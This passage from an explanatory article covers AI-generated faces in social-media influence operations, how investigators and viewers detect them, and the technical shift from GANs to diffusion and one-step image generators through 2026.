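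Imitators soon offered invented anime characters and Airbnb listings, and Wang added a site for cats. The cats looked much worse because, according to Inverse, their model had learned from random cat pictures, including memes, while the face model had learned from tidy, aligned portraits. Wang later moved the face site to StyleGAN2. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, a study of Twitter, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) thought the site was the likely source of most generated profile pictures there.

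### Influence operations

Ten months after the site opened, generated portraits appeared in an influence operation, a coordinated campaign that uses deceptive accounts to sway public debate. On 20 December 2019, Facebook removed more than 900 pages, groups and accounts, some of them on Instagram, tied to The Beauty of Life (The BL). This outlet was reportedly an offshoot of the Epoch Media Group, which publishes *The Epoch Times*. The network had spent more than $9 million on advertisements promoting Donald Trump, according to Ricker and colleagues.

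Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019) investigated the network for the analytics firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in *#OperationFFS* (for "Fake Face Swarm"). They found generated portraits on dozens of accounts and knew of no earlier use of fake faces on that scale. But most of the evidence in DFRLab's summary (2019) concerns the accounts' behaviour. The operators had created some accounts in batches, a few minutes apart, and some accounts posted through an automation tool called Postcron. Many shared almost nothing but The BL's posts. People in Vietnam managed groups about American politics, and in some groups every administrator was fake. Other accounts used photographs from elsewhere online, sometimes of a person whose apparent sex did not match the invented identity.

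Using a stolen photograph risks exposure, because a reverse image search can find other copies on the web and lead an investigator to the person it shows. A newly generated face has no earlier copies to find, and it shows no real person who might complain.

StyleGAN puts the eyes in almost the same place in every portrait because the FFHQ photographs it was trained on were aligned. Investigators use this to detect fake profile pictures by making several of them semi-transparent and laying them on top of one another. If the pictures are GAN portraits, the eyes line up while the hair and backgrounds blur, whereas in ordinary snapshots the eyes blur too. The method needs a group of suspect pictures, since many real portraits also have centred eyes, and cropping can defeat it.

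A single picture often contains other clues. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, list unrealistic hats and collars, glasses that merge into the skin, earrings that merge into the ears, and surreal backgrounds. They saw clear defects in 60% of the fake profiles they inspected.

Graphika used both kinds of evidence in September 2020 on PeaceData, a supposedly independent left-wing news site that Facebook linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The site's invented editors recruited real freelance journalists, who were unaware of the deception. Graphika concluded that GANs had generated six of the editors' portraits, citing asymmetries, distorted backgrounds and unusually close alignment. The operation was tiny, with 13 Facebook accounts, two pages and five Twitter accounts, according to the technology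 news site The Next Web. About 14,000 accounts followed the pages, but only a little over 200 followed the English-language one.

Later that month Facebook removed a Chinese network of 155 accounts that posted mainly about Southeast Asia, including Beijing's interests in the South China Sea. The Next Web's *Facebook removes Chinese network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces* (2020) reports that Graphika suspected 12 of the profile pictures were AI-generated. Some of the operators may have cropped their portraits or added stickers to disguise them. Others used stolen photographs.

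By 2022 the practice was routine. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it had removed that year used GAN portraits, Bond (2022) reported in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* for the American broadcaster NPR. Because this is a share of operations rather than accounts, an operation with one generated portrait counts as much as one with a thousand. The Chinese network, with its 12 suspected portraits, would have counted in full. The figure also excludes any operation that Meta failed to find.

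The FBI and Europol have both warned that AI-generated content will become more common in cybercrime and foreign influence operations. The known cases involving generated faces are less alarming than those warnings. PeaceData reached few people, and The BL's accounts had given themselves away in several other ways. Ben Nimmo, who had moved from Graphika to Meta by 2022, told Bond that generated portraits can even backfire, because investigators start to recognise them on sight after looking at 200 or 300, and the picture becomes one more reason to examine the account. These are only the operations that investigators caught, and a well-run one might escape detection.

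### How many accounts used generated faces

Twitter offers the best counts, because until 2023 researchers could collect a random 1% of all public tweets as they appeared. Yang and colleagues took such a sample on 1 June 2023 and obtained 254,275 accounts. They turned the overlay trick into a number. With positions measured as fractions of the picture's width and height, let $L$ and $R$ be the detected eyes and $L_{\text{GAN}}$ and $R_{\text{GAN}}$ the places where a GAN puts them:

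$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\|L - L_{\text{GAN}}\| + \|R - R_{\text{GAN}}\|}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

The divisor keeps the result between 0 and 1. If each eye in a 400-pixel picture lies 8 pixels from the expected place, each distance is 0.02 and $\mathcal{G}$ is about 0.014. A threshold of 0.02 caught 99.4% of the profile pictures in a collection of 1,420 known fakes.

The eye test also flagged 1,181 accounts in the random sample, which two of the researchers sorted by hand. They agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces and that 113 were at least likely to be. By their judgement, about nine in ten of the flagged accounts were false positives, because real portraits are so much more common than GAN faces. The two counts give a prevalence of 0.021% to 0.044%, or roughly 8,500 to 17,900 of the accounts active on a given day. Yang and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because the test can miss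 stretched or tilted pictures.

Ricker and colleagues arrived at a similar figure by a different method. They collected 14,989,385 profile pictures in March 2023 and trained a neural network to tell faces from Wang's site from real ones. Twitter compresses and resizes pictures, which can hide the traces that detectors rely on, so they uploaded their training images to Twitter and downloaded them before training. To check doubtful portraits, they ran StyleGAN2 backwards and looked at how closely it could reproduce each one. Using this method, one annotator classified 99 of 100 test images correctly.

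The network flagged 7,723 accounts, or 0.052%. Ricker and colleagues estimate that it missed about 3% of the fakes and that 1.4% of the flagged pictures were real. Their percentage is slightly inflated relative to the other study's because they left out accounts with no picture of their own.

Most of these accounts had little reach, with a median of 60 followers compared with 165 for other accounts. More than half were created in the first weeks of 2023, and nine months later Twitter had suspended 52% of them, compared with 5% of a comparison group. One cluster of 1,579 accounts sent strangers meaningless strings of English words with a Chinese hashtag. Its operators had created all but three of the accounts within five days, and about 95% had exactly 106 followers.

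Much of the other content was about giveaways, cryptocurrency and pornography, though some accounts posted about elections, vaccines or the war in Ukraine. The collection of known fakes shows a similar mixture. One group of 246 accounts replied to other users with forged screenshots of Elon Musk's posts that led to scam sites. Another 1,066 amplified the same few accounts, including those of Musk, the US president and an anime distributor, for reasons Yang and colleagues could not work out.

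Both surveys looked for StyleGAN-type faces on one platform in 2023. Faces from diffusion models may lack the fixed eye position and familiar defects of StyleGAN faces, so neither figure is an upper limit on the number of accounts that use generated faces of any kind today.

### Whether people can tell

In an experiment by Bozkir and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, viewers were better at telling real faces from those made by older GANs than from those made by StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

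In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested whether people could tell 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2 from 400 photographs in FFHQ. Each set had 50 faces for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and the researchers removed pictures with obvious artefacts. Viewers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A short lesson on artefacts, with feedback after every answer, raised accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points. Viewers also rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*.

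Elizabeth Miller, Amy Dawel and colleagues (2023) found that people judged White StyleGAN2 faces to be human more often than photographs of real White people, an effect they named AI hyperrealism. The effect did not hold for faces of people of colour, and Dawel attributes this difference to training data with too many White faces. Miller's participants saw only White faces, so the comparison between races must rest on other data. University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* adds that the people who most often mistook generated faces for real ones were also the most confident.

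In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 FFHQ photographs. They compared ordinary viewers with super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some groups first had about five minutes of training. These groups saw six flawed faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and practised on ten more with feedback.

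Without training, ordinary viewers recognised only 31% of the fakes, and super-recognisers 41%. The trained groups reached 51% and 64%. These percentages can mislead, though, because a viewer who calls every face fake will catch all the fakes. Gray and colleagues therefore also calculated sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, $F$ is the share of real photographs that the viewer calls fake, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. A viewer who calls 30% of the fakes but 45% of the photographs fake scores about −0.4, which means the viewer sees a difference but mistakes which faces are real. Untrained ordinary viewers averaged −0.49, which is consistent with Miller's hyperrealism. Training raised the average for ordinary viewers to −0.07, about chance, and for super-recognisers from 0.02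 to 0.74.

A second version of the test showed a fake and a photograph side by side, so that a tendency to answer "real" could not affect the result. Training helped less in this version. Ordinary viewers chose the fake 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers chose it 54% of the time without training and 64% with it.

Gray and colleagues suggest that their viewers did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces. That is doubtful, since StyleGAN3's advance was in movement, which doesn't show in a still picture. The choice of the 80 faces is at least as likely a cause. None had hats, glasses or hands covering the face, which removed some of the places where GANs make visible mistakes.

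*Too good to be true* (Dunn and colleagues, 2026), a study from UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University, gave a slightly more favourable result with StyleGAN2 faces. It tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people, again after removing pictures with obvious flaws. According to *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), people of average ability did only slightly better than chance but were consistently confident. Super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a more motivated control group by 7%. StyleGAN2 was more than six years old by then, although the university's announcement presents the result as one about the most advanced generators.

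Dunn and colleagues think that super-recognisers notice how average the generated faces are, with regular proportions and high symmetry. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested the role of averageness using 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces. Both StyleGAN2 and diffusion faces were closer to the average than photographs were, but within each kind of picture, viewers classified the more average faces no better or worse than the others. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in Dunn's data averageness affected only the super-recognisers' judgements. Truncation is unlikely to be the only reason GAN faces are so average, since diffusion faces were about equally so.

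### Newer generators

Two recent studies found opposite results on whether fakes from newer generators also look more real than photographs. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used pictures from ChatGPT, which they attribute to the diffusion model DALL-E. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used Adobe Firefly, also a diffusion model. The table compares their results with those of Gray's untrained ordinary viewers.

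| Study | Generator | Fakes judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | 69% | about 54% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT | 80% | 62% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 43% | 74% |

The 54% is a rough estimate from the group's average sensitivity and its bias towards answering "real". Overall accuracy was 43% in Kramer's study, below chance, and 65% in Ivory's.

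Ivory and colleagues offer two explanations for why they did not find hyperrealism. Miller's faces came from a GAN, while theirs came from a diffusion model, and Miller showed only White faces, while theirs were racially mixed. Neither difference explains why their results disagree with Kramer's, because Kramer also used what the study describes as a diffusion model, and Kramer's photographs represented four racial groups equally.

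The way the pictures were prepared is a more likely explanation. Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT 96 FFHQ photographs and asked it to create a new, fictional person for each one, with the same gender and ethnicity and a similar background and lighting. They then adjusted each fake's colour, brightness, contrast and blur by hand to match its photograph, which removed the clean, polished look that might have exposed the fakes. Ivory and colleagues did not match their 20 fakes to individual photographs, and their viewers who said they paid attention to smooth skin did better.

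Kramer's 110 participants also received no feedback, whereas Ivory's 172 first saw four labelled fakes and four labelled photographs, then practised on three pictures with feedback. Viewing time cannot explain the gap, because Ivory's participants saw each face for only 2.75 seconds and Kramer's had unlimited time.

In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026) also found diffusion faces less photorealistic. Their study supports Ivory's result but isn't independent evidence, because Ivory's Firefly pictures came from their collection. Perhaps Firefly's faces, or this set of them, are easier to recognise as fake than ChatGPT's. Although the diffusion faces looked less real, viewers still trusted them more than real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

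Further experiments by Kramer and colleagues show how much the task can affect detection, even with the same pictures. Viewers identified about 32% of ChatGPT's fake pictures of celebrities as fake. Knowing the celebrity's face well helped them accept real photographs but not reject fakes. The share rose to 56% when a new group saw each picture between two labelled photographs of the same celebrity. Viewers cannot make this comparison for an invented person, because no such photographs exist.

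Participants in all of these experiments were also told in advance that some of the faces were fake. Social media users get no such warning, and Ivory and colleagues think detection rates may be substantially lower outside the laboratory.

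## How diffusion models overtook GANs, 2021 to 2026

The newest fakes in those experiments came from diffusion models, which began to overtake GANs in 2021. A diffusion model is a single network trained to remove noise from pictures, with no discriminator.

### Learning to remove noise

Each training example starts with a real image $x_0$. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

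$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost none of the image remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$.

For example, a pixel with value 1, noise of −0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ has a noisy value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the network predicts the noise correctly, subtracting 0.6 × (−0.5) and dividing by 0.8 recovers the original 1. If it predicts zero noise, the recovered value is 0.625 and the loss is 0.25.

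A diffusion model generates a picture from pure noise in many small steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler uses the prediction to estimate a clean image, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. A single step would produce a blur, because many clean images are compatible with a very noisy one, and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average. Over many steps, the broad layout forms first and the fine detail last.

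In a GAN, each network's task keeps changing because the other network is learning too. A diffusion model is trained against a fixed target, so it avoids the imbalance and oscillation that can occur when two networks compete. Every training image also counts towards its average error, so failing to learn a rare kind of image increases the loss, whereas a GAN can omit such images through mode collapse. Diffusion models are slower at generating images, typically needing tens to hundreds of passes through the network where a GAN needs one (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, *Vision-centric generative AI models*, 2026).

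### The 2021 result

In early 2021, diffusion models held the record on CIFAR-10's small images but trailed GANs on harder datasets. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that GANs led because researchers had spent years refining their architectures and because GANs could trade variety for quality by truncation, which diffusion models had no good way to do.

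They first changed the architecture, a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of the same size. They applied attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other, at more resolutions and with more parallel heads. They also borrowed the blocks that BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN, used for shrinking and enlarging. Together these changes lowered the FID on 128-pixel ImageNet pictures from 13.21 to 10.21.

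Their network also contained a close relative of StyleGAN's AdaIN:

$$\mathrm{AdaGN}(h, y) = y_s\,\mathrm{GroupNorm}(h) + y_b$$

GroupNorm normalises the activations $h$ in groups of feature maps instead of one map at a time. The scale $y_s$ and the bias $y_b$ come from the noise level and the class label, whereas StyleGAN computes them from the latent code. In a separate test, replacing this layer with simple addition worsened the FID from 13.06 to 15.08, so part of the diffusion model's advantage over GANs came from a technique used in GANs.

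For the second problem, Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance. They trained a classifier to recognise the class $y$ of a noisy image. Each denoising step draws the next image from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and guidance moves the mean to

$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

This pushes the image towards whatever raises the classifier's probability for the class. The scale $s$ acts like an exponent on that probability. If the classifier gives one candidate image a probability of 0.8 and another 0.4, guidance weights the first over the second by 2 to 1 at $s = 1$ and by 1,024 to 1 at $s = 10$.

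The next table gives their results on ImageNet at 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator's range covers.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
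| Diffusion, guidance scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion, guidance, 25 steps | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Diffusion, guidance and upsampling | 3.94 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model clearly lost to BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN on this dataset. With guidance, its FID was much better than BigGAN-deep's, but the GAN still had higher precision. The diffusion model's advantage was mainly that it covered more of the variety in the data. Dhariwal and Nichol judged the two models' samples similar in perceptual quality, but noted subjects that only the diffusion model produced, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and a tench with nobody holding it.

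Most of the diffusion results used 250 sampling steps. With 25, the model still beat BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels and roughly equalled it at 128 and 512. The best score came from guiding a 64-pixel model and enlarging its images with a second diffusion model.

Without guidance, the diffusion models beat StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 on photographs of bedrooms, horses and cats (for horses, an FID of 2.57 against 3.84). Dhariwal and Nichol did not test faces, the subject on which GANs were strongest.

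Guidance raised an awkward possibility. Following a classifier's gradient is a little like what a GAN generator does with its discriminator, and the FID is itself computed with a classifier. Perhaps guided models only scored well because they had learned to please classifiers. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier to find out. During training they hid the class label $c$ at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. Sampling then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

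$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Classifier-free guidance combines the network's predictions with and without the label, so it needs two network evaluations per step. If the network predicts 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, a weight of $w = 2$ gives $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. The trade-off between variety and quality was much the same as with classifier guidance, so it does not depend on a classifier's gradients.

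### Pictures from text

A StyleGAN trained on FFHQ makes only centred portraits of invented people. Shifting its latent code can change the pose or add glasses, but it can't produce a scene such as two people repairing a bicycle in the rain. Text-to-image models take a description of such a scene as input, where earlier models took a class label.

CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions. The first DALL-E, from the same year, generated pictures from text with an autoregressive transformer, which needs one pass for each piece of the image. By 2022 the field had moved to diffusion. Latent diffusion models helped by compressing each picture with a separate network and removing noise from the compressed version, which, as Tselepi and colleagues explain, considerably reduced the computation needed. Shirvani (2026) writes in *Image Generation Models* that combining diffusion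 with text models made it the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems.

In 2022 Karras, Aittala, Aila and Laine, who had worked on the StyleGAN models, turned to diffusion models and published a study of how best to design them. Their model, EDM, had an FID of 2.39 on FFHQ faces at 64 pixels, better than StyleGAN2's 3.32, but it needed 79 network evaluations per face.

### Whether GANs lost on quality

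Diffusion models did not consistently score better than GANs on image quality, though better pictures are the usual explanation for their success. In 2022 Axel Sauer and colleagues introduced StyleGAN-XL, a much larger StyleGAN that generated images in one pass. It reached an FID, where lower is better, of 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, compared with 3.94 for Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model. In 2023 GigaGAN, which could also generate pictures from text, reached 3.45.

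However, StyleGAN-XL's score may overstate how good its images look to people. Its discriminator and the FID both use networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so the generator can learn features that lower the FID but that people do not notice. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which such a discriminator lowered the FID without improving how human viewers judged the images. The same caution applies to StyleGAN-XL's FID of 2.19 on 256-pixel FFHQ faces.

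Huang and colleagues' own model, R3GAN, uses no such network. They wanted to show that a GAN could be both simple and stable, and they began with the loss. In the usual game, the discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator can succeed by pushing all its images just across the boundary, wherever that is easiest. R3GAN instead judges each generated image against a real one, a scheme that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018. With scores arranged so that higher means more real, the two networks play for

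$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. If the real image scores 2 and the generated one scores 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. Only the difference counts, so the generator has to keep up with every kind of real image it may be paired with.

Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss does not always converge, but that it does when it starts near the solution and includes either the R1 penalty or the similar R2 penalty, which limits the discriminator's slope on generated images. In practice they needed both. They tested small networks on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, made by combining handwritten digits. With R1 alone, training broke down with both the ordinary and the paired loss, as the slope on generated images exploded. With both penalties, the ordinary GAN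 produced 693 of the kinds and the paired version produced all 1,000.

They then took StyleGAN2 apart and rebuilt it. They trained each version in the following table on 256-pixel FFHQ faces for a short run, which ended when the discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without styles, noise inputs and other special features | 12.46 |
| With the paired loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
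| With modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions, which allow wider layers | 7.51 |
| With blocks that widen in the middle | 7.05 |

The loss accounts for only 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after the stripping, although Huang and colleagues argue that its stability allowed them to change the architecture. Part of the change in the middle of the table comes from network size, because stripping removed almost a quarter of the generator's weights and the residual blocks restored most of them. Size does not give the last row an advantage over the first, since the final generator is slightly smaller than StyleGAN2's.

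With full training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on 256-pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 (lower is better). Its recall, which measures how much of the data's variety a model covers, was 0.49 at that size, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. At 64 pixels, R3GAN's FID of 1.95 beat the diffusion model EDM's 2.39, with less than half as many weights and only one pass through the network per image. Across datasets, its recall was similar to that of diffusion models or slightly lower. The diffusion models in the comparison were several years old, and R3GAN has no equivalent of StyleGAN's controls for editing a face. Huang and colleagues did not test it on 1024-pixel portraits or on generating images from text.

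GANs were still at least competitive on faces, but they had fallen behind at generating a wide range of subjects. Diffusion models improved steadily as researchers made them larger and trained them on more varied data, while large GANs needed special tuning for each size.

### Transformer GANs

Work on that weakness began to succeed in September 2025 with GAT, the model introduced in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026). Both of its networks are transformers, and they work on compressed images, as latent diffusion does. A 256×256-pixel image becomes 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. GAT also uses R3GAN's paired loss, but approximates the two penalties to reduce computation.

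Simply enlarging such a GAN caused two problems. The generator's early layers contributed almost nothing, so Hyun and colleagues had several intermediate layers produce images too. They added noise to these images, most to those from the earliest layers, and passed them to the discriminator. Larger networks also tended to diverge, because the same learning rate changed their outputs more at each update, so they set the rate in inverse proportion to the network's width. The largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 pixels.

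In May 2026 the same three researchers presented a successor, CAT, in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026). In GANs that show the discriminator intermediate images at several resolutions, each image has to look real, but nothing makes them versions of the same picture. The distance between an intermediate image and the final one was often more than 80% of the final image's magnitude. CAT penalizes this distance, which lowered the FID of a small version from 5.43 to 4.06. CAT's generator also brings back a mapping network and style-like scaling, which R3GAN had removed.

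The largest CAT reached an FID of 1.56 in a single pass, while the best multi-step diffusion model in Hyun and colleagues' comparison scored 1.13. But GANs are no longer the only models that can generate images in one pass. In the same month, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) introduced W-Flow, which has no discriminator and reached 1.29 in one pass. By October, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reported a one-step model with a lower FID than the multi-step diffusion model.

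| Model | Kind | Network evaluations | FID, ImageNet at 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| GigaGAN (2023) | GAN | 1 | 3.45 |
| GAT (2025) | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| CAT (2026) | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| W-Flow (2026) | one-step, no discriminator | 1 | 1.29 |
| RAE+DiT-DH (2025) | diffusion | at least 100 | 1.13 |

These scores are for ImageNet, which has a thousand labelled classes of animals and objects. FFHQ contains only carefully aligned, unlabelled faces, and the ranking of models can reverse between the two datasets. Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model beat the best GAN on ImageNet, but in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a diffusion model of their design scored 8.41 on 256-pixel FFHQ faces, worse than StyleGAN2's 3.78. One likely reason is that classifier guidance needs labels, which FFHQ lacks. CAT's low ImageNet score is therefore good evidence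 that GANs can scale up, but very little evidence of how well they generate portraits.

The FID is also becoming less informative at this level because some one-step models now train on the Fréchet distance itself. They reach an FID of 0.72, but the score is no longer an independent test of them. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) ranks generators by a different distance, on which real photographs score 1. The best previously released model scored about 2.05, and the paper's own model scored 1.30.

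### Adversarial losses in fast diffusion models

Engineers now also use discriminators to speed up diffusion models. In distillation, they train a copy of the model, the student, to produce in one to four steps what the original, the teacher, produces in dozens. Adversarial distillation adds a discriminator that compares the student's pictures with reference pictures.

The discriminator is usually a large pretrained, frozen network with small trainable parts attached. In *NitroFusion2* (2026), the frozen network is a diffusion model. The student's picture and the reference picture receive the same amount of noise and pass through this model, and the small parts learn to tell them apart. The loss has the same form as the one Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014.

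Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, measured how much the discriminator adds. Their three-step student first learned to copy the teacher by squared error, which gave an FID of 5.23. Adversarial training on real images, with an extra loss for matching the requested class, then lowered the FID to 1.11. For a student that had spent only a tenth as long copying, the FID fell from 60.58 to 1.69. The order of the two stages probably matters. Mescheder and colleagues' proof covers only GANs that start close to a solution, and copying a good teacher is one way to get there. The choice of frozen network also mattered, since adversarial training did not improve the student when a plainer one was used.

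Such losses are common in practice. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) compares seven fast versions of SDXL, an open text-to-image model, including SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning, all of which use an adversarial loss in some form. Most combine it with other losses because adversarial training alone had been unstable and produced images that matched prompts poorly. ROAD uses only an adversarial loss, and its critic collapsed until Li and colleagues limited how strongly each layer could amplify its input, much as the early Wasserstein GANs had needed a limit on their critics' slope.

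In one step, ROAD reached a better FID on everyday photographs (11.03) than the original many-step SDXL (19.29). But on two measures trained to predict which pictures people prefer, ROAD was about level with SDXL and behind Hyper-SDXL, a fast version of SDXL with a much worse FID of 33.66.

### Image generators in 2026

Diffusion still underlies well-known open models. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a diffusion transformer, which removes noise with a transformer instead of a U-Net. Many newer systems use flow matching, a closely related method that learns a path from noise to image and can generate the image in fewer steps. Tselepi and colleagues describe a revival of autoregressive generation beginning in 2024, with models that generate images faster than diffusion transformers and achieve competitive results on ImageNet.

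Companies often keep the methods behind their leading commercial systems secret. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), the model took the largest lead ever recorded on a leaderboard where OpenAI and Google had been alternating in first place. OpenAI called it a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it uses diffusion, autoregression or both.
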